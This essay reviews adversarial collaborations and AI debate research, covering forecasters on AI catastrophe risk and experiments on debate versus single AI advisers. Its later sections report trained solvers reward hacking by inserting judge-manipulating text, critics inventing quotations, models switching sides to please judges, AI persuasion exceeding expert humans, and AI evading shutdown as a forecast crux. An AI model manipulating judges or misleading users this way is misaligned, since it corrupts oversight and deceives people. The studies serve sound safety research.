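The theory is attractive because it deals with puzzles such as the Boltzmann brain problem. In some models of the universe, particles very occasionally form a working brain with false memories by chance. If the universe lasts long enough, these brains will vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Someone who reasons from these numbers should conclude that she is probably one of them. But then her memories of learning physics are probably false too, and she has lost her reason for believing the argument. Müller replies that the numbers are irrelevant, and that she should expect the simplest continuation of her present state. An ordinary afternoon is much simpler than suddenly dissolving in hot radiation.

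McQueen's first objection was that Müller had not explained what his probabilities are probabilities *of*. If a self is a thing that moves from pattern to pattern, and a surgeon put the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, the self would have to go into one and leave the other body without one, and nobody could tell which. A self might instead be only a bundle of connected patterns, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought, but then something has to connect them. A realist can point to continuity in space and time, but Müller's patterns are not in space or time. In one pattern you read the next sentence and in another you throw the page away, and nothing seems to make one of them you rather than the other.

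McQueen's second objection used one of Müller's own examples. Müller had written that an insect near the edge of a table might carry information about the edge in its nervous system without being aware of it, so that its state would make a fall likely. McQueen asked why a brain floating in chaos would not carry traces of the chaos in the same way. If it did, dissolving would be the likely continuation, and Müller's solution would fail.

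Müller accepted that the conclusion would follow if the brain carried such traces, but argued that almost no brain formed by chance would. The information that a brain A and its surroundings B carry about each other is

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

where S is entropy, a measure of disorder. When chance has produced both, the entropy of the whole is very close to the sum of the two parts, so the difference is close to zero. Neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of such a brain gives much indication of what is about to happen to it.

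His answer to the first objection was weaker. He pointed out that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. But he conceded that this defence works less well for him, because physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment many times in front of other people, and people generally can't check his that way. He agreed that he had to explain his probabilities better and that his publications had said too little about how people should predict their future when much of their own state is hidden from them.

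Müller kept both of his basic postulates, and he and McQueen leave readers to decide whether his answers work. They consider the project a success, partly because it brought out a difference between their disciplines. Müller mainly wanted a theory that makes predictions, and McQueen wanted to know what its terms mean. This difference is worth knowing, but it is not one of the two concessions their procedure asks for, and they do not say which of those they reached. The article also has roughly the form they hoped to replace, with objections from one author followed by replies from the other. McQueen writes no separate response, so readers can only infer from the joint evaluation whether he is satisfied.

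### Twenty-two forecasters and the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a larger collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in March 2024. They wanted to know why thoughtful people disagree so much about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of annual output.

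The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament, had reasoned well and seemed willing to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events) and two were specialists. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved the specialists in this group.

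The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with an opponent. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would usually be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
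|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the discussions caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited anything like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, not counting one who was correcting a typing error, and four lowered them. By comparison, about a third of the scientists Isch and colleagues surveyed after experimental collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs.

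In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's main arguments fairly well. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, noticed an exception. The sceptics' leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group argued, among other things, that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised the other side. If ten independent steps are each 80% likely, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time. So a curator could make either extinction or survival look unlikely by choosing which one to break into steps.

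### Why the cruxes did not close the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

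This is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If a sceptic now says 0.1%, and p is the chance that by 2030 she will say at least 1%, then

p × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so p ≤ 10%

She can't consistently expect to change her mind very much, however good the question is.

The two groups also wanted to know different things. Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would change their minds about the risk. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would change their minds. Each camp would learn most from seeing its own experts change their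 minds. This may be reasonable rather than tribal, since experts would presumably have a reason for changing their minds. But it suggests that an opponent's argument may have to persuade someone the learner already trusts before it persuades her.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% and 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought about the large mammals that disappeared when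 humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff, and held three question sessions for them with experts on AI risk. They had a good reason, because critics of the earlier tournament had suspected that superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for concern. The sceptics hardly changed their views after hearing that case in a form its supporters had chosen. The concerned group did not get an equally thorough course in scepticism, so the project shows less about what would have changed their minds.

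Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute reported a similar result from the earlier tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Specialists and superforecasters barely influenced each other in four months of discussion, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project will be settled in 2030. That will show which group made better short-term forecasts, but the institute leaves open how much this should affect anyone's confidence about 2100.

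### A list of things both camps accept

Two other camps on the future of AI looked instead for common ground. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors described a future in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI's effects would be gradual, like those of electricity or the internet.

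That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. Nicholas Carlini, who had written neither of the original works, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

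Much of the statement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both camps accepted | Where they still differed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029. If people developed and deployed it within a decade, the effects would not be normal. | Whether it is likely within a decade, and whether a laboratory could build it without long feedback from the real world |
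| Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI | AI may outscore human experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028. | How much high scores reveal about real work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other controls would still work on strong AGI |
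| AI that does AI research | Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. | Whether it would lead to an explosion in ability or run into limits, such as a lack of real-world data |

They also agreed on policies such as independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and not giving AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

Some of this agreement required no concession from either camp. Both can accept that strong AGI within a decade would have extraordinary effects, because they disagree about whether it will come that soon. But Kapoor and Narayanan did take a risk by accepting that if it did come that soon, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Few people in a long public argument say in advance what outcome would count against their view in this way. Kokotajlo's side made a less definite commitment, saying that strong AGI was more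 likely than not within the decade.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas had moved somewhat towards the other camp by then. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not credit their opponents' arguments. This shift may explain why they could accept, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

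The policy recommendations also come from what the two camps agree on. A government unsure which camp is right can use them, because they make sense on either view. Support from both camps is weaker evidence that the recommendations are correct, because everyone who signed the statement studies or writes about AI, and such people tend to benefit when companies publish more about their systems and governments hire more technical experts. As with the two campaign groups that both wanted more authority over school lessons, neither camp had much reason to look for the strongest objection. An official worried about the cost of audits, or a worker who did not share the camps' view that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, might have raised a stronger objection.

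### Objections that came from working together

The realism project gave readers at least one objection that neither side alone would probably have given them. Müller had used the insect example without seeing the trouble it could cause for Boltzmann brains. Earlier critics had made a weaker objection, that his theory predicts a boring future for everyone, and he answered it by pointing out that simple rules can produce very surprising results. McQueen found the better objection after learning to state the theory under Müller's supervision. But a philosopher who knew Parfit's work could have written the objection about selves without Müller's help.

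The forecasters showed readers which popular arguments mattered to neither camp. Six of the possible cruxes would have made no difference to the median person in either group, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether governments would require companies to test AI models before releasing them. A sceptic who pointed to slow growth would therefore have been attacking a claim that the typical concerned participant did not rely on. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* criticises published forecasts for giving too little of the reasoning behind them, but judges that this project did better than the others because it listed cruxes and measured how much of the disagreement they explained.

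The joint statement did the least of this, because the two camps did not set out to develop new objections to each other's views. It does describe both positions fairly and record Kapoor and Narayanan's useful commitment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, has a section on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and the statement was not meant to provide one. It covers the next few years, where the camps mostly agree, and leaves their largest disagreements for later.

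A reader can often tell whether two camps agreed through argument or by leaving out what they disputed by checking what anyone gave up. Müller gave up the claim that his published account of the probabilities was good enough because of McQueen's objection. Most of the eleven points in the joint statement required no such change from either camp.

If vegetarian campaigners and livestock farmers wrote a statement of that kind, they might agree to oppose cruelty on factory farms, label meat honestly and pay for research into what animals feel. They would probably leave out whether it is wrong to kill a cow that has lived well. The student could accept every sentence and still come away thinking her original question was less disputed than it is.

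## Experiments comparing two opposed AI advisers with one

The designer of an AI debate picks the question and assigns two systems opposite answers, so the systems can't leave out the question that divides them, as two camps writing a joint statement can. If the question has a known answer, researchers can measure whether people who hear both systems judge more accurately than people who hear only one.

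### A lone adviser as a stand-in for a curator

In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Experimenters usually pick the consultant's answer at random from a right one and a wrong one, so it argues for the right answer half the time. Consultancy is the closest these experiments come to a single curator, because the consultant chooses which evidence the judge hears, how to present it, and what to say if she asks what it left out.

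A judge would be right 50% of the time if she always believed the consultant, and would keep her starting accuracy if she ignored it. The consultant helps her only if she can tell from one side's arguments when that side is wrong.

Carro and colleagues summarise the early experiments. In 2023, Julian Michael and co-authors found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debates of this kind between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton's team tried questions without a hidden text and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen. That benefit would still matter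 to a learner, because a curator can easily keep such evidence from her.

### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

The early studies did not account for what judges already believed. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The participants judged specific claims that experts had already checked against journal articles.

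A judge answered true or false and stated her confidence. She then had three rounds with either one AI adviser or two opposed ones, and could question them before answering again. All the advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could cite the relevant sources. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
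|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI advises them. Rahman and colleagues report a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, but this is the difference between their final scores under the two procedures. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and the rest of the difference came from the single adviser making them less accurate.

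Sceptical judges gained as much from debate as mainstream ones did, but they also improved with one adviser. Their final scores in the two conditions differed by 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so it is unclear whether a second adviser helps them at all. This is unfortunate, because people who distrust the experts are an obvious audience for a procedure that does not require them to trust one source.

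The 60.0% average for consultancy combines two very different results. In the 218 sessions where the lone adviser argued for the truth, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. In the 230 where the adviser argued for a falsehood, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Judges started with the right answer in 140 of those 230 sessions and kept it in only 49.3% of the 140.

So a lone adviser who told the truth did more for judges than a debate did. If q is the share of questions on which the adviser argues for the truth, and judges respond to it as they did here, one adviser matches debate when

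0.84q + 0.37(1 − q) = 0.70, which gives q ≈ 0.70

An adviser who is right more than 70% of the time would be better than a debate on average, and a decent tutor surely is that accurate about ordinary facts. But an adviser who wants to mislead will do so on particular questions, and the learner doesn't know which ones. On those questions she would be right only 37% of the time. Debate makes her much more accurate when the adviser is dishonest, though somewhat less accurate when it is honest.

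Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

### Unfamiliar science

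Most people had heard plenty about COVID-19 before that experiment. Carro and colleagues instead chose scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, and each person judged only one question.

One question was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The AI model defending the false statement argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". In the same round, its opponent pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying paying passengers in 1976. A lone consultant arguing for the false statement could have made the "cannot ban" argument without mentioning Concorde.

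The share of people who were right rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53) after reading a debate about their question. It fell from 51.25% (41 of 80) to 48.75% (39) among those who talked to a single consultant. Only the rise was statistically significant.

These figures are hard to compare because the groups started at different levels. The debate group began ten points behind and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more errors to correct, and some of its rise may be unlucky guessers returning towards 50%. The final scores differ by about nine points. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

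### Keeping right answers

A fairer comparison separates the people who started out right from those who started out wrong. Both teams published enough percentages to calculate the figures for each group. The table uses only the mainstream judges from the COVID-19 experiment, because the sceptical judges changed their answers in much the same way under both procedures. Its last column answers the first section's question about the 200 beliefs by showing how likely a belief with a 50% chance of being true is to be true once the learner has heard the arguments and kept it.

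| Claims | Advisers | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Chance that a kept belief is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | One | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52% |
| COVID-19 | Two, opposed | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) | 60% |
| Unfamiliar science | One | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 49% |
| Unfamiliar science | Two, opposed | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58% |

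Adding a second, opposed adviser made people much less likely to give up right answers, but it did not help them correct more of their mistakes. A lone adviser changed many people's minds, but those who started out right were about as likely to switch as those who started out wrong, so a belief that survived its arguments was hardly more likely to be true than before.

The hypothetical independent opponent in the first section raised the chance that a belief was true from 50% to 69%. In these experiments, debate raised it to about 60%. That is a gain, but a learner who treated a belief's survival in one debate as strong proof would be overconfident. The numbers for unfamiliar science are also small enough that a few people answering differently would change them noticeably.

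People who had talked to one consultant became 16 points more confident on average, although they became no more accurate. Those who had read a debate became about 10 points more confident.

Debate also left many mistakes uncorrected. Before the session, Carro and colleagues asked everyone about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among people who got this wrong, correct answers to the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after a debate, but more than half still chose the false statement after reading a good argument for the true one.

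In another experiment, the researchers showed participants a debate and then tested them on a different question about the same topic. Participants answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. A debate may correct a particular claim without much changing the broader belief behind it.

### Votes and discussion among judges

People rarely settle public questions alone, so it matters whether groups do better. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. When the researchers gave more weight to confident people's votes, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

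Most of that improvement comes from the debates, because 54% to 63% of individuals in the same experiments were correct after reading a debate. If three people are each correct 60% of the time and err independently, their majority will be correct about 65% of the time. Voting therefore seems to have added a few points at most.

After reading a debate, some participants discussed it in small groups with a neutral coordinator. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If the student watches a debate about harvest deaths and then finds that her friends who watched it agree with her, their agreement should not make her much surer of her answer.

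### Opponents who know more than the judge

Developers would like AI models to judge debates too, because people are slow and expensive, but the results are mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%, and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy. Many of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so an honest debater could add little new information, but a dishonest one could still mislead them. Rahman and colleagues had better results when they gave GPT-4o the background and opinions of their human participants: it judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people.

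Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. They also addressed a problem with the usual form of consultancy: a consultant forced to defend an answer it would not endorse may do it badly. In their version of consultancy, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its own solution to a weaker judge. For debate, they added a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge could see the whole problem, so neither side had evidence hidden from the judge.

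The researchers tested five pairs of models. Each judge's score was the average of how well it recognised right solutions and how well it recognised wrong ones. In three pairs, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points with the researchers' main instructions. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, without making them reject many more right ones.

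In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge merely noted the disagreement. These judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues point out that the successful pairs were also the most capable overall.

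The pattern plausibly holds for people too. A livestock farmer who has never seen a wheat harvest would be little help to the student on field mice. A farmer who had studied wheat harvests would help only if she looked into what he told her, instead of recording that farmers disagree.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the replies, and judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and one criticism. This seems to count against Mill, who thought an objector must have the chance to show that an answer to his objection fails. But a judge of a computer program can follow up the criticism by testing the program on an example, and replies may matter more for a judge who can't check anything herself.

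### Training an adviser to win

The AI systems in these experiments argued because they were prompted to. A company might go further and train a system by rewarding it whenever an AI judge accepts its answer. The system could then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a Google model to solve competition mathematics problems, and a weaker Google model judged whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic's reward was the share the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them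 only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Eventually, almost all its solutions contained text meant to manipulate the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Nobody had told the solver to deceive. This is the closest experimental support for the worry that an AI adviser rewarded for satisfying people could start misleading them, even if its developers didn't intend it.

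With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. The critic's two-point gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length, which impressed the judge, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They think a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment from the same year, by Wells and others, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

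Telling the critic to be honest did not help much. One version of its instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it hardly ever conceded, because it was not rewarded for conceding. Someone rewarded only for opposing will raise objections even when nothing is wrong.

When the researchers weakened the judge so that it probably could not solve the problems itself, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply undid much of the harm, although a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. This fits the results from Elasky and colleagues and suggests that Mill was right about listeners who have to rely on the two sides to check each other.

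In a further test, the researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. So an opponent may know what is wrong with a curator's argument and still fail to convince the learner.

### When only one camp has a strong advocate

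In the experiments with human judges, the two debaters were copies of the same model, so neither side had a better advocate. Real camps are rarely so evenly matched. Vegetarian campaigners might have the best AI system available while the farmers rely on a human spokesman, or the other way round.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how large this advantage could be. In most of their 18,978 conversations, an AI or a human messaged someone to try to move them towards a position on British policy. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

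On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, a conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

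Each conversation had only one persuader, so the study resembles consultancy more than debate, and it measured persuasion without checking who was right. Nobody has yet shown what happens when a person hears an AI on one side and a champion debater on the other. If the debater's effect simply subtracted from the AI's, the person would end up 4.6 points closer to the AI's position, whether or not it was correct. But hearing any opponent could make the person more careful, or the AI could make more claims than the debater had time to answer.

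The second possibility is worth taking seriously because of how the AI persuaded people. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

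When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to human length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting length and speed could therefore make an unequal debate much fairer. Kenton and colleagues needed a word limit for a similar reason, and in the protocol by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, the arbiter restricts how much each side may write. But some true objections take a long time to explain, and a strict limit favours whichever side has the simpler story. Someone also has to enforce the limit, and nobody does when a campaign's chatbot messages a voter privately.

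Giving both camps the same AI would remove the difference in skill, but it might also give someone new control over which objections the audience hears. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying these systems could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a model argued much better for vegetarianism than for eating meat, the audience might conclude that the farmers had a weak case.

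The effects of a single conversation faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people who replied to a follow-up had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which the researchers could no longer detect. The study doesn't show the effects of repeated conversations, such as a learner's weekly sessions with a tutor or personal AI adviser.

### How far consultancy resembles curation

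A consultant in these experiments argues openly for one side, so a learner can discount what it says. The student's tutor raises objections to his own view and answers them, and she has less reason to be on guard with someone who seems to have considered both sides. The experiments may therefore understate how much a skilled tutor could sway a learner by choosing which objections she hears.

The experiments may also overstate the danger of an ordinary single adviser. Experimenters made most of the consultants argue for a falsehood half the time, which few tutors would do. The sessions were also short, so advisers had no chance to hold back a hard objection until the learner had changed her life around a belief, and they had no say in which questions she thought about.

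None of these studies included an adviser that claimed to present both sides while quietly favouring one. Researchers could easily add such an adviser by telling an AI to give the case for each answer but weaken one of them, then compare its listeners with people who heard an open advocate or a debate. If the seemingly balanced adviser misled people more than the open advocate did, debate would be more valuable than the present results suggest.

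Researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the answer. Carro and colleagues chose questions whose answers anyone can verify, and noted that a debate on a subjective question might change people's minds without showing that their judgement had improved.

People changed their answers less often after hearing two advisers debate than after hearing one, a format called consultancy. For unfamiliar science, 25% changed after a debate and 43% after consultancy. The researchers could call this an improvement because they knew that the answers people kept after debates were more often right. If the student kept her original view after hearing two AI advisers argue about killing animals, nobody could tell from the experiment whether she had kept a sound belief or a prejudice.

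## Whether the opponents are independent of each other

Two AI advisers in a debate disagree because somebody told them to. If they are copies of one model, they may also overlook the same arguments, and the student could hear a lively debate that leaves out the best case against her view. Human groups have a similar problem when they appoint a devil's advocate, and psychologists have compared these advocates with people who really disagree.

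### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that a dissenter means what he says. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with her that the amount should be low. The third either also agreed, argued for a high amount because that was his true opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in the last two cases.

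Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their original position. A real dissenter used the same arguments, so any difference between the two men's effects must have come from what participants believed about them.

In a follow-up published in 2001, the researchers compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first agreed with the position he argued, knew that the second disagreed with it, and did not know what the third thought. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants came up with, and the real dissenter did better than all three advocates. The result for the first advocate is the most surprising, because participants knew he believed what he was saying.

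In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This doesn't quite explain the advocate who agreed with the position he was assigned. Perhaps people assumed that he would keep objecting whatever they replied, and saw no point in looking for an answer that would satisfy him. If so, a student could think less hard about a livestock farmer's argument when the tutor repeats it word for word than when the farmer makes it.

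Real disagreement also affects which evidence people look for. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at stopping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people who have just met a real opponent are less sure they already know the answer.

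Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research is more favourable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that groups using a devil's advocate had outperformed groups that relied on expert advice without conflict.

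These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no dissent, while the later experiments compared them with real dissenters. A devil's advocate is probably worth having when nobody in the room disagrees, as might happen if everyone in the student's class is vegetarian. But the advocate has usually read the same books as everyone else, and can raise only the objections that occur to him.

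### Models that argue against their own answers

An AI debater with an assigned side is a kind of devil's advocate, though it is not obvious that a model has any view of its own. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "prior belief" modestly, as the answer it gave most often when asked the same question five times. They put 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They told the models to answer clearly and not to stay neutral. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which even one model was inconsistent.

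A prior belief in this sense is an answer that a model gives repeatedly when it has to choose, even when the wording changes. It need not involve conviction, and the researchers call their method relatively weak. The method also removed more than half of the questions, leaving 145, including whether a judge should take a bribe and whether a personal trainer should lie about his certificates. Questions that divide thoughtful people, such as the student's, seem more likely to get inconsistent answers and be removed.

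Each model then read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's prior belief, and chose which side to defend. A model that put duty ahead of retribution, for instance, might read that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge was said to favour, but rarely switched when they read no description.

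The models had instructions to persuade the judge, so switching may just have been good tactics. But a company gives an adviser a similar goal when it rewards the adviser for pleasing users. If two such advisers knew that the student was a vegetarian and could choose their sides, both might defend vegetarianism. The organiser would have to assign one of them the case for eating meat to get a debate.

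A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates with instructions to be objective. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs. The researchers see this as support for the main assumption behind AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation, that the judge shared the debaters' views, seems at least as likely. In the debates, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model was defending it. If the debaters and the judge all start out against taking bribes, a debater will win more often when it argues against bribery, even if sincerity has no effect. The researchers accept that the judge's own leanings probably mattered a good deal. To separate the two explanations, they would need judges who disagreed with the debaters.

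They also asked another model, GPT-5, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its prior belief. GPT-5 generally preferred the arguments against it. These were clearer and more relevant, cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes people more effort and produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt whether this carries over to AI. The explanation may just be that a position that is hard to defend requires a fuller argument and usually loses anyway.

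This is fairly good news for a learner who wants to hear the other side at its best, because a model can apparently write a strong case for an answer it would not choose. But it is limited to the arguments it can find.

### One model on both sides

In both of the main debate experiments with human judges, the same model argued both sides. If the model can't generate an objection, neither copy will raise it, however strong the incentive to win.

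In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. They expected that copies of a model trained to be truthful might drift towards one position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to stick to a general line, such as that supersonic airliners had never really existed. This was a sensible way to get a usable experiment, but it meant that the experimenters partly created the disagreement that people read.

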